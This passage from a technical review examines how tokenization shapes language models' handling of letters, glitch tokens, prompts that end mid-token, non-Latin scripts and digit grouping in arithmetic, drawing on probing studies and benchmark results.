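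Activation patching comes closer to a test of cause and effect. The researcher runs the model on two prompts with different answers, for example "The number of a's in apple is" (one) and "The number of a's in ada is" (two). Then they run the "ada" prompt again, but copy in the activations of one component from the "apple" run, and see whether the output moves towards "1". If Δ is the score of the correct answer for "apple" minus the average score of its rivals, the effect is

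$$P_{\text{restored}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{ada}}}{\Delta_{\text{apple}} - \Delta_{\text{ada}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the component restores the whole difference, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative value means it shifts the output in the opposite direction. Datta and colleagues found no attention head (a component that moves information between positions) with a strong and consistent effect. Most effects were below 5% and scattered over many layers. One head in the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B had a negative value of 10% to 15%, which somewhat supports the idea that late components work against the right answer. However, Datta and colleagues used only pairs where the model favoured the right answer for the first prompt, so the patching results cover cases where the model succeeded, while the logit-lens results cover cases where it failed. The copied activations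 also carry all the component's information about "apple", not just the number of a's.

### How much of the count is really there?

The claim that the models "know" the count rests mainly on the 80% figure, which is hard to interpret. Datta and colleagues trained one probe per letter, on words grouped by how often the letter occurs. Few words contain two q's, so the probe for q probably only had to distinguish words with no q from words with one, and random guessing would get half of those right. For common letters, a probe can again use word length as a shortcut, because words with three e's tend to be longer than words with one. Datta and colleagues thought further controls unnecessary because the test words were all new to the probes, which prevents memorisation, but a probe can still use length on a word it has never seen.

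Acharya and colleagues had the same problem in their own data. In their first version, word length alone predicted the count 43.9% of the time, against 31.1% for always giving the most common answer. The probes on the models' activations beat such word-only guesses in only 2 of 16 models. After the lengths were made equal, guesses without any counting were still right 61% of the time, because about half the questions with the answer three were about the letter e, and a word with no repeated letters can only have the answer one. After they redesigned the data to remove these clues too, the accuracy of the best word-only guess fell to 40.4%, and the probes beat it in 14 of the 16 models, by at most 26 points.

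So the signal is real but much weaker than "above 80%" suggests. The comparison isn't exact, because Acharya and colleagues probed at the answer position, where Datta and colleagues also got lower scores. With three worked examples in the prompt, the models' own answers were 10 to 15 points less accurate than the probes, and this gap was about the same in models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The gap may still overstate how much of the signal the models fail to use, because each probe learned from hundreds of labelled examples.

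About half of the signal also remained when the prompt mentioned the word and the letter but asked no question, so at least that half can't be a count the model made in response to a question. It may be a by-product of how the network represents words.

When Acharya and colleagues asked for a word's last letter, larger models had more information at the answer position, and the increase occurred in the later layers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the probe beat the word-only guess by 25.7 points at the answer position and 30.7 points at the word itself. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the margin was larger at the answer position, at 43.4 points compared with 34.4 at the word. They found no reliable growth of this kind for counting. That agrees with Datta and colleagues, who saw no improvement between their smaller models and those of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Neither study covers the largest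 models or models that write a reasoning trace.

### Counting when nothing is hidden

The bracketed lists of Ait Hou and colleagues showed that models also miscount items that are directly visible in the input, and even simpler lists cause errors. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Each "apple" was one token. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B always answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14. The two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

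The errors depended on details unrelated to hidden letters. Llama-3.2-3B gave the right answer when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words. Llama-3.2-1B didn't, but it counted ten 0's or ten 1's correctly. Some of the gain in the experiments that put commas between letters may therefore be unrelated to making individual letters available to the model.

A linear probe recovered the number of repeated words almost perfectly in the three models that failed. Venkatesh infers that the models represent the count correctly and that a late component overwrites it. But the 13 probe prompts for repeated words differed only in how many copies of the word they contained, so the count was always the length of the prompt minus a constant. A probe that detects prompt length would do just as well.

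The interventions are more informative. Besides attention heads, each layer contains an MLP block, which transforms the activations at each position separately. Venkatesh used the logit lens to trace the wrong answer to one such block in Llama-3.2-1B and to two in Llama-3.2-3B, all in the last quarter of the network. In the 1B model, the leading number was 12 before the block and 8 after it, whether the list had 8 words or 15. Venkatesh then switched off this block in the 1B model and, in the 3B model, replaced the later block's output with its average over lists of ten different words.

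| Words in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, normal | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, block switched off | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, block replaced by its average | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Neutralising the block in the 1B model never produces a correct count, and the one answer that had been right becomes wrong. This is evidence against the claim that the block was only hiding a correct count. The 3B model fits that claim much better. When its block is neutralised, its answers follow the length of the list and are never off by more than one.

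Ait Hou and colleagues also probed their seven models, which are larger, with 14 to 72 billion parameters. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still gave the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% with shuffled labels. A probe trained to predict the wrong number the model was about to give succeeded only 40% to 76% of the time. List length may have helped the probes here too, because longer lists have more tokens, but the result at least shows that models well above 9 billion parameters can answer wrongly even when a probe can read the true count.

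Qwen and Gemma 27B both tend to replace odd numbers with even ones, but the cause may differ. Reversing and halving the output of a late MLP block fixed 20% to 25% of these failures in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma. In Qwen, this change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Writing out the steps worked, as it did with letters. When asked to list the items before giving the total, Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B got at least 98% right, and OLMo 32B at least 97%.

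### A readable count and a used one

Probes cannot show whether a model uses the information they detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, points out that activations may contain information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) gives a geometric explanation of how a model could represent a count without that count affecting its answer. A model's score for a digit is the dot product of its final activations and that digit's row in the output table. If the activations shift at right angles to the digit rows as the count goes up, the shift doesn't change any digit's score. Garcia measured the angle in three models while they counted things in a passage, such as cats. The cosine of the angle was at most 0.032, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is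 perfect alignment, and on average it was no higher than for random directions.

Garcia then retrained only the output rows for the digits 1 to 9 in Qwen3-8B. With the answer restricted to those digits, accuracy on counting characters rose from 49.3% to 98.0%. Fitting these nine rows to labelled examples is nearly the same as training a linear probe on the last layer, so the result shows that the count is readable there, but not whether the original model used it. For counting things in a passage, the same retraining gave 60.7% accuracy with only digits allowed and 0% when the model could write freely, because spaces, line breaks and punctuation outscored the digits. To get correct answers in free writing (83.1%, on a mix of counting and addition), Garcia had to retrain part of the attention mechanism, which may also have taught the model something new.

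Models demonstrably use at least one character count, the number of characters already in the current line, which they need in order to break lines at a fixed width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) traces this count to attention heads in the first two layers, whose combined output adds up the lengths of the tokens. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tests whether the count affects line breaks by removing, from one early layer, the three directions that best capture it. This made the line breaks much less accurate, especially for wide lines, while removing random directions had no effect.

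This is the kind of sum in Boman's proof, with each token's length in place of its number of r's, and models do it without writing anything down. It is unclear why they learn it for line breaks and not for the r's in "strawberry". The Language Log reader's explanation, that there are too few examples of letter counting to learn from, would fit, since every text with fixed-width lines helps train a model to track line length.

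## Which other text tasks does tokenization make harder?

Many people ask chatbots to correct a text, hide part of a card number or line up the columns of a table. These tasks depend on single characters, as does counting the letters in a word, which few people need a chatbot to do. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) has 1,700 questions covering ten tasks of this kind. The questions require only simple reasoning, so that wrong answers would mostly come from misreading characters.

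The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models tested, except in the last row, which gives a score from 0 to 1 that is lower when a model misses differences or reports ones that don't exist. DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and GPT-5 write a reasoning trace before answering. o4-mini appears twice, once with a small allowance for reasoning and once with a large one.

| Task | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high | GPT-5 |
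|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write out the keystrokes for a text | 13 | 86 | 95 | 95 | 96 | 99 |
| Work out the text from keystrokes | 0 | 0 | 94 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| Morse and Caesar ciphers | 0 | 30 | 43 | 14 | 38 | 40 |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein strings | 0 | 77 | 85 | 86 | 98 | 97 |
| Restore text with look-alike characters | 12 | 70 | 77 | 20 | 47 | 91 |
| Mask digits in card and phone numbers | 8 | 54 | 96 | 86 | 88 | 98 |
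| Align the columns of a table | 6 | 41 | 24 | 34 | 59 | 36 |
| Read a tree drawn with slashes | 25 | 78 | 95 | 83 | 95 | 96 |
| Read a map from the game Sokoban | 37 | 79 | 99 | 74 | 89 | 98 |
| Read a map from the game FrozenLake | 47 | 93 | 99 | 79 | 87 | 99 |
| Find rows and columns of five in Gomoku | 43 | 53 | 93 | 77 | 97 | 97 |
| Find diagonals of five in Gomoku | 35 | 30 | 81 | 42 | 97 | 94 |
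| Find differences between two ASCII pictures | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The two o4-mini columns are the cleanest comparison because they use the same model and tokenizer. On Gomoku diagonals, a larger allowance raised the model's score from 42% to 97%, while its answers to the Gomoku questions grew from about 2,000 tokens to 13,000. The model could evidently recover the characters, but it had to write a lot to do so.

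Hou and colleagues blame tokenization for many of the errors. But they did not repeat the questions with the characters separated, so it is unclear from the scores whether models failed because tokenization hid the characters or because they lost track of the many steps. DeepSeek-V3 gave the correct keystrokes for 86% of texts but never gave the correct text when it started from keystrokes. Its answers to the keystrokes-to-text questions averaged 21 tokens, too few to apply the backspaces one at a time, so these failures seem to come more from a lack of working space than from hidden characters.

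Longer reasoning traces don't always help. DeepSeek-R1 once used over 12,000 tokens breaking down a single row of a Gomoku board. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did best on the biological strings with a trace of about 2,000 tokens, and got worse when Hou and colleagues forced it to continue reasoning.

### Reversing and editing words

To reverse "strawberry", a model has to recover its letters and then write "yrrebwarts", a string it has hardly ever seen, so its learned patterns of what usually comes next help little. Recognising a palindrome also requires reading the letters in both directions. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from 2026, answered roughly nine in ten of SyntaxBench's palindrome questions correctly. Mid-sized models therefore still make some errors, but far fewer than the claim that they "cannot reverse a word" would suggest.

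Splitting a model's input into smaller tokens can help or hurt, and whether a task involves spelling doesn't reliably predict which. Zheng and colleagues changed only the segmentation of Llama 3.1 8B's input, splitting it into single-character tokens. The model's score rose from 49.7% to 57.4% when it had to give five words whose first letters spell a random acronym, but fell on CUTE, which includes inserting, deleting and replacing letters. Its accuracy at choosing the right description of a piece of code rose from 68.6% to 82.9%, although that task doesn't obviously depend on letters.

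GPT-5's remaining weakness in this area is the ciphers, where it got 40% exactly right. Its answers were close, with an average similarity of 0.96 to the correct text. Similarity is 1 − (edits / length), where "edits" is the number of single-character edits needed to fix the answer and "length" is the length of the longer text. A person with a Morse table would also make occasional mistakes in a long message.

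### Typing errors and look-alike characters

A typing error can break a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces, but the meaning is usually still recoverable. Zheng and colleagues randomly split unchanged texts into smaller pieces than usual and tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models kept between 73% and 93% of their normal performance over 20 benchmarks, with the strongest model keeping the most.

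Models that had only learned to continue text answered oddly split text with misspellings, such as "haviin" for "having". Zheng and colleagues concluded that these models understood the text but took it to be full of typing errors, which they imitated. Models trained to follow instructions replied in normal English.

Models find it harder to restore altered text exactly than to understand it. The Greek letter α looks much like a Latin "a", but computers store it as a different character, so swapping one for the other changes the tokens a model receives. *SubTokenTest* asked models to undo such substitutions, which imitate the errors of software that reads scanned print. With a small thinking allowance, o4-mini restored only 20% of the texts perfectly, but the average similarity was 0.94 because it typically got only a few characters wrong in each text. GPT-5 restored 91%, so the problem was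 small but still present in the best models of 2025.

Hou and colleagues also trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B to read how often each character occurs in a string. The probes did best on normal words and special symbols, worse on misspelled words and worst on random letters. This seems to conflict with SyntaxBench, where most models measured the length of random strings more accurately than that of English words. The results may differ because the probes used only a string's last token. A random string has more tokens, so more information has to reach that position for a probe to read it.

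### Tables and drawings made of characters

Aligning columns in a text table is hard for a model because it receives the table as one long sequence of tokens rather than the rows and columns that people see. A single token may hold several spaces, or a column border together with part of a cell. To pad "pun" to the width of "strawberry" in the row below, the model must account for the words' lengths, three and ten letters, and write exactly seven extra spaces, which may themselves form one token.

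Reasoning helped least consistently with writing aligned tables. DeepSeek-R1 aligned 24% of its tables, while DeepSeek-V3, which writes no reasoning trace, aligned 41%. The measure is doubtful, though, because a 7-billion-parameter model with the lowest score for table content reached 57.1% on alignment, almost the best result. Several alignment scores are not whole numbers, unlike most other percentages in the benchmark, which suggests that Hou and colleagues calculated alignment only over the tables that a model managed to produce. GPT-5's score of 36% shows that it often left columns misaligned, but the ranking of models on this task means little.

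Models have improved far more at reading layouts. In the ASCII-picture task, the model compares two "randomart" images and lists the position of every difference. These images are small patterns of characters that some security software prints so that people can compare encryption keys by eye. To find a position in the grid, the model must add up the lengths of the tokens before it, which is also what makes it hard to locate letters and extract substrings. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.07 and GPT-4 scored 0.04, with GPT-4 writing 79 tokens on average. GPT-5 scored 0.98 and wrote about 6,600. By 2025, the best models could read such drawings, but they needed to write a lot of text to do it, while a person can just look at the picture.

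### Rhyme and syllables

Tokenization can make rhymes harder for a text-only model to recognize because it can hide how words are spelled. Spelling is the most regular clue to pronunciation in text, but it isn't always enough. For example, "night" and "kite" rhyme despite their different endings, and "cough" and "tough" don't rhyme even though both end in "ough". The model also has to infer pronunciation from what people write about words and how they use them in verse.

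Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, tested this with 200 rhyming and 200 non-rhyming pairs of English words. The rhyming words always differed in their last three letters, so that rhymes couldn't be identified by shared endings. They trained probes to recognise rhymes from a model's activations, then repeated the test with slashes between the letters, so that "boy" became b/o/y. The table shows the probe accuracy at each model's best layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

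| Model | Normal text | Letters separated by slashes | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 66.2% | 79.1% | 38% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 72.4% | 83.9% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 82.7% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.7% | 85.4% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 85.1% | 26% |

Separating a word's letters with slashes makes rhyme easier to read from a model's activations. The result for ByT5, a model that takes in text byte by byte, also suggests that separating letters helps. Its 580-million-parameter version reached 81.0%, about the same as Llama 3 8B with normal text. But when Liao and Shi asked models whether two words rhyme, the slashes did not reliably improve the answers. Letter counts, too, could be read from the activations better than models used them in their answers. Similarly, GPT-3's rhymes hardly improved when users spaced out the letters.

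For syllables, Liao and Shi measured how far a tokenizer's splits depart from syllable boundaries. A word has *n* gaps between its letters. Let *b* be 1 at each gap where the tokenizer splits the word and 0 elsewhere, and let *c* mark the syllable boundaries in the same way. The distance is the share of gaps where the two disagree:

$$\text{STAD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|b_i-c_i|$$

"Musical" has the syllables mu-si-cal. If a tokenizer splits it as mus·ical, the syllable and token boundaries differ at three of the six gaps between letters, so the distance between the two splits is 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes explained up to 94% of the variation in syllable counts for words with a distance of zero, and 79% for words with a distance above 0.25.

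This comparison is flawed because when the distance is zero, every token is exactly one syllable, so a probe can get the number of syllables by counting tokens, without any knowledge of sound. Predicting pronunciation is a fairer test, and there the same model's best figures were 39% and 35%. Even that difference may have another cause. Liao and Shi found that badly split words more often have relatives in other languages, and such words may have less regular spellings.

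The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 4,200 examples, some of which spelled out pronunciations in phonetic symbols. The model improved at rhymes, syllables and pronunciation with its tokenizer unchanged, but lost about one point on each of two general tests. So part of the weakness came from a lack of practice rather than from tokenization. The study included no models newer than 2024 or larger than 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much of the weakness persists in the strongest models of 2025 and 2026.

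### Tokens that a model hardly ever met

Some failures come from the tokenizer's vocabulary. In early 2023, ChatGPT could not repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" and gave "distribute" instead. Rumbelow and Watkins came across this and similar strings while grouping tokens by their embeddings (*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, 2023). They asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of its 50,257 tokens, then gave the few thousand suspect tokens to ChatGPT, which failed to repeat 374 of them.

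They described 241 of these tokens as "merely confused". For example, "bsite" was repeated as "website". About 133 produced stranger responses. ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and GPT-3 sometimes answered a request to repeat " guiActiveUn" with "You are a banana." People now call such tokens glitch tokens.

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that these strings were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the text used to train the model. In the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp*, readers traced several of the strings to a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. Its most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times, often enough for their usernames to become tokens. If developers later filtered out those comments, the model would have had almost no chance to learn what the tokens meant.

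GPT-J, which shares GPT-2's tokenizer, offers a check on this explanation. The 50 tokens nearest to the centre of all its embeddings include " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 13 tokens for single bytes. Judging by their numbers in the vocabulary, these are exactly the 13 byte values, out of 256, that UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, never uses. Properly stored training text can't have contained them, and they appear alongside the usernames.

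Systematic searches found the problem in many models. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) looked for suspicious embeddings, checked the candidates with prompts, and typically found that 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary was badly under-trained. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li et al. (2024) analysed 7,895 glitch tokens from ten models.

Glitch tokens persist in open models of 2026. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, when asked about "fort awesome", described a library of icons, but when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, described a game about building forts. With thinking off, Qwen3.8-27B failed to repeat 16,884 of its 248,320 tokens (6.8%), and Gemma 4 31B failed to repeat 8.3% of its tokens.

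These figures are much higher than 1% because they include fragments such as "bsite", which models tend to complete. Byte-pair encoding produces many such fragments. For example, Qwen3.8's tokenizer forms "rastructure" as a step toward "Infrastructure", and the fragment stays in the vocabulary although it seldom appears alone. Tang and colleagues also report rates of 12% to 20%, but those include tokens that a model can repeat yet can't spell or measure, which is the ordinary letter problem.

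Tang and colleagues' repair also tests whether the representation causes the failures. It replaces a glitch token's number with the numbers of other tokens that spell the same string, without changing the text or the model. Across ten models, this fixed 85% of the failures, or 82% when they counted only failures to repeat the string. Glitch tokens are therefore among the clearest cases of a representation failure. However, the new split has to suit the token, and they searched for the best one each time. Splitting into single characters or bytes fixed only 32% to 54% of failures in the three models where they tried it.

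The evidence that leading closed models are still affected is weak. OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023. Tang and colleagues list GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as still affected, but rely on forum posts. One post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, reports strange replies to the message "see the below" followed by a dash. Its author concluded that the model was continuing what looked like an unfinished prompt, an explanation that doesn't involve rare tokens.

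### Prompts that end inside a token

A tokenizer treats the end of a prompt as the end of a token, even if the user stopped in the middle of a word. This can make the obvious completion much less likely. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that the small model OLMo2-1B gives "ld" a probability of only 0.0005 after "Hello wor", but gives " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello".

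The model has learned from text in which " world" is always one token. When it receives " wor" as a separate token, it has good reason to expect anything except "ld", since the tokenizer would otherwise have used " world". The problem can arise whenever cutting the prompt and its continuation separately gives different tokens from cutting them together:

$$\text{encode}(\text{prompt}) + \text{encode}(\text{continuation}) \neq \text{encode}(\text{prompt}+\text{continuation})$$

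A stray space at the end of a prompt makes the text harder for a model to continue. Most English words reach the model with the space before them attached, as in "␣strawberry". If the prompt already ends with a space, the usual token for the next word would add a second one.

English speakers can avoid this by ending on a whole word, but that doesn't always work in other languages or in code. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese Wikipedia fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In German, which joins words into compounds, the range was 3% to 38%. For example, *Eigelb* (egg yolk) consists of *Ei* and *gelb* but is split as E·igel·b, so the boundary between the two words falls inside the token *igel*. In code, at least half of the boundaries after punctuation fell inside a token with every tokenizer except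 Gemma's.

Xu and colleagues gave models a sentence or piece of code to repeat, with the beginning of the repetition already written. In one version the beginning stopped after a complete word or punctuation mark that was only part of a token. In the other they moved the end back to the previous token boundary. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, a model from 2025:

| Text | Ends between tokens | Ends inside a token | Inside, with token healing | Inside, with ByteSampler |
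|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.9% | 15.4% | 99.1% | 100% |
| German | 89.5% | 16.4% | 83.2% | 100% |
| Code | 88.5% | 5.1% | 94.1% | 100% |

Token healing removes the prompt's last token and lets the model write it again, provided that the new text matches the removed text. ByteSampler, by Hayase and colleagues, considers every valid token sequence that could cover the prompt and picks one according to the model's probabilities. It needed about one extra run of the network per prompt. The model and the user's text stay the same, so the forced boundary must have caused nearly all of these errors.

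Bigger models did no better. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because bigger models learn more thoroughly how their tokenizer usually splits text, and so give the correct continuation a lower probability. The drop in accuracy overstates the harm in ordinary writing, because some answers marked wrong were natural alternatives, such as leaving out the Chinese words for "a", but a missing colon or underscore in code is a real error.

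Chat users rarely encounter the problem because special markers separate their message from the reply. It still occurs when a model continues the user's own text, especially in code completion. DeepSeek-V3's developers tried to reduce it by randomly splitting some punctuation tokens during training, but they did not report how well that worked.

### Scripts other than Latin

In Chinese, a token can cover several characters or only part of one. The three characters 是一个 ("is a") can form one token, so a prompt that ends after 是 ("is") stops partway through that token. UTF-8 stores most Chinese characters as three bytes, and a character without its own token is split into several tokens that are not characters themselves. *Fishing for Magikarp* describes tokens that hold only some of a character's bytes, which it makes little sense to ask a model to spell.

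A larger Chinese vocabulary splits text into fewer tokens, but those tokens still do not line up with words. The tokenizer of Tencent's Hunyuan has 45,131 Chinese tokens and Llama 3's has 4,301, yet word boundaries fall inside tokens at nearly the same rate, 24.9% and 24.5%. Hunyuan-4B, a small model built for Chinese, repeated Chinese text correctly 94.0% of the time when the prompt ended between tokens and 16.4% when it ended inside one. This test measured how well the model continues text, so it does not show whether models count or spell Chinese characters worse than English letters.

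## How does the splitting of numbers affect arithmetic?

Byte-pair encoding merges digits that often occur together, so it can give 710 its own token but leave 711 in pieces. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, give this example for GPT-3's tokenizer, which split four-digit numbers in several ways. Many developers have since adopted a fixed rule for splitting numbers. The table shows how the three main rules split 1000070, with · marking each split.

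| Rule | 1000070 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1·0·0·0·0·7·0 | Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma 1 to 3, Qwen up to Qwen3 |
| Groups of up to three, from the left | 100·007·0 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 |
| Groups of up to three, from the right | 1·000·070 | Arcee's Trinity models |

According to *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), recent OpenAI tokenizers split numbers into groups of one to three digits by default. Claude 2.1, from 2023, used plain byte-pair encoding for numbers, but Anthropic does not publish the rules of its current tokenizers.

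Grouping digits in threes shortens the text, so a nine-digit number takes three tokens instead of nine, but the vocabulary then needs 1,110 number tokens instead of ten. The software splits from the left by default because it reads the text in that direction and takes three digits whenever it can.

Splitting numbers from the right takes more effort. Arcee AI chose this method for Trinity because of Singh and Strouse's results, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). Arcee's first version of the rule sometimes took minutes to split a document with a very long run of digits, so the company replaced it with a faster procedure that gives the same groups for runs of up to 510 digits.

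### Lining up the columns

People who add on paper write units under units and thousands under thousands. Splitting numbers into three-digit groups from the right preserves these columns. In the sum 999950 + 120 = 1000070, grouping from the left and grouping from the right both split the numbers to be added as 999·950 and 120, but the answer becomes 100·007·0 from the left and 1·000·070 from the right.

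With groups from the right, number the groups 0, 1, 2 and so on, starting at the right. Let *a* and *b* be the groups of the two numbers, *s* the groups of the answer, and *c* the carry, which starts at 0. Then

$$s_k = (a_k+b_k+c_k) \bmod 1000, \qquad c_{k+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{a_k+b_k+c_k}{1000} \right\rfloor$$

The first step is 950 + 120 = 1070, which gives 070 and a carry of 1. The second is 999 + 0 + 1 = 1000, which gives 000 and another carry. That carry becomes the leading 1, so the answer is 1·000·070. Each token in the answer depends on the tokens in the same column and any carry from the column to its right.

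When digits are grouped from the left, the answer is split as 100·007·0. The token 007 combines the last digit of the thousands column with the first two digits of the next column, so no simple rule connects it to one pair of tokens in the question. The grouping also depends on the answer's length. If the second number were 49 instead of 120, the answer would be 999·999, and its tokens would line up with the columns.

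*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) scores tokenizers on alignment by comparing their splits with the places where commas would go. If only splits inside the number count, 1·000·070 scores 1 and 100·007·0 scores 0. Splitting the number into single digits would score 0.5, because it makes both correct splits but also four extra ones, even though the columns always line up. Meister trained models that differed only in their tokenizers and found that measures of digit handling correlated with accuracy on tasks.

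Under all of these rules, models still have to write a sum from left to right, even though carries move the other way. The leading 1 in 1000070 depends on the hundreds column, four places away, so the model has to work out the carry before it writes anything. People avoid this by starting with the units.

### What commas did for GPT-3.5

Singh and Strouse tested alignment on OpenAI's 2023 models. They could not change the tokenizer, so they put commas in the numbers. GPT-3.5's tokenizer never combined digits with a comma in one token, so it grouped the digits of 8,302,080 from the right but split 8302080 into 830·208·0. Each number to be added had seven to nine digits, and the prompt contained up to eight solved examples in the same format.

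With eight examples, GPT-3.5 solved 68 of the 90 problems (75.6%) without commas and 88 (97.8%) with them. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 improved from 84.4% to 98.9%.

Singh and Strouse tested two other possible explanations for why commas help. The first is that numbers with commas are more familiar from the training text. But spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well, even though few people write numbers like 8#302#080. The second is that commas add tokens, which give the model more computation before it answers. To test this, they put separators between groups counted from the left, which added the same number of tokens to the prompt. In another version, they added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change recovered the lost accuracy.

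The first check does not rule out unfamiliar groups of digits as the main problem, because replacing commas with hash signs still produces familiar groups. The pattern of errors is evidence against that explanation. Singh and Strouse wrote 1,300 further problems and sorted them by the length of the answer. Without commas, GPT-3.5 got about 94% right when the answer was as long as one of the numbers to be added, but only 8.25% (33 out of 400) when the answer was longer than both. If unfamiliar groups were the main problem, accuracy should have been low on both kinds of sum.

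These results also suggest that the columns don't all have to line up. When a seven-digit and a nine-digit number have a nine-digit sum, grouping digits from the left lines up the sum's groups with those of the longer number but not the shorter one. GPT-3.5 usually answered these problems correctly, but it failed when the sum's groups lined up with neither number.

The errors followed a pattern. In the sums with longer answers, the model almost always gave an answer of the right length. Whenever an answer of that length was wrong, its first three digits were right and its fourth, where the second token starts, was wrong. The number of carries in a sum made no clear difference to accuracy.

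Carrying seems to explain the few errors that remained after commas aligned the digit groups. In 24 of these 25 errors, the last digit of a token was off by one. A carry from the next group changes that digit, and the model has to predict the carry before it has written that group.

GPT-3.5 could also add the commas itself. When the examples showed it how to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question already included them. Writing only the answer with commas helped less. The model could regroup the digits by writing them out, but it evidently did not do so within a single pass.

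The effect persisted in later versions of GPT-3.5, shrank in GPT-4's June 2023 version and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models overcome the bad grouping better and that GPT-4 Turbo was smaller, but OpenAI had not published the sizes. They also point out that the best test would train the same model several times with different digit rules. (Others have changed the groups directly in an open model's input, without separators or retraining.)

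### Reading digits and writing them

A tokenizer determines both how a model receives the numbers in a question and how it writes the answer. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) separated these effects by training very small models from scratch on sums with answers no higher than 999, such as 347 + 231 = 578. They reversed the digits, putting the units first, so that a model writing one digit at a time never had to predict a carry. The table shows how many answers were exactly right.

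| Numbers in the question | Answer in single digits | Answer as one token |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| One token each | 98.6% | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues argue that the format of the answer matters most. A model that writes 578 as one token must choose among a thousand possibilities in one pass, and if it chooses wrongly, the training signal does not show which digit was wrong. A model that writes single digits chooses among ten possibilities three times and gets a separate signal for each. Models with the same answer format also had similar training curves, whatever the format of the question.

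In the table, when the answer is one token, splitting the question into digits raises accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9%, about as much as splitting the answer does. This result doesn't support the further claim that the format of the question hardly matters. The figures need some caution because they are averages over the five most accurate saved versions of each kind of model, and those versions came from different training settings.

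Probes showed that the formats also change what the models compute. At the equals sign, probes could read only the first digit of the answer in the models that wrote single digits, but all three digits in those that wrote one token. When Baeumel and colleagues restored the normal order of digits, so that the first digit could depend on a carry, the second digit became partly readable too. Probe accuracy for it rose from 11% to 29% in the model with single digits throughout, and from 12% to 69% in the model that received whole numbers, where guessing would give 10%. The models had learned to compute information about the second digit before writing the first, although training never directly rewarded them for it.

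Baeumel and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that full-size models look ahead by about one digit, which is too little for 999950 + 120. The leading 1 of the answer depends on a carry from the column to its right, 9 + 0, which produces a carry only if it receives one. The same is true of the next two columns.

Full-size models show a similar difference in how they add. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate pathways for hundreds, tens and units in models whose tokens hold up to three digits, but only one pathway in models with single-digit tokens. This makes sense because a model that writes three digits at once has to compute all three in the same pass.

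When a whole number is one token, its digits are hidden from the model, like the letters in a word, but models seem to have learned to recover the digits and work with them. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) tested whether Llama 3 8B could pick the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit. The model was right 92% of the time when the hundreds digit differed, compared with 97% for tens and 94% for units. If it represented numbers by their size, differences in the hundreds should have been the easiest to detect. When the model added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected only one digit of the answer.

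It is therefore risky to compare models on arithmetic without considering their tokenizers. Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025 and found that 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens without mentioning the difference.

### Is 9.11 larger than 9.9?

Some models have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this error to the tokenizer, which often splits 9.11 as 9·.·11 and 9.9 as 9·.·9, so that the model compares 11 with 9. Another possible explanation is that 9.11 does come after 9.9 when they are dates or software versions, and "9.11" also recalls the attacks of September 11.

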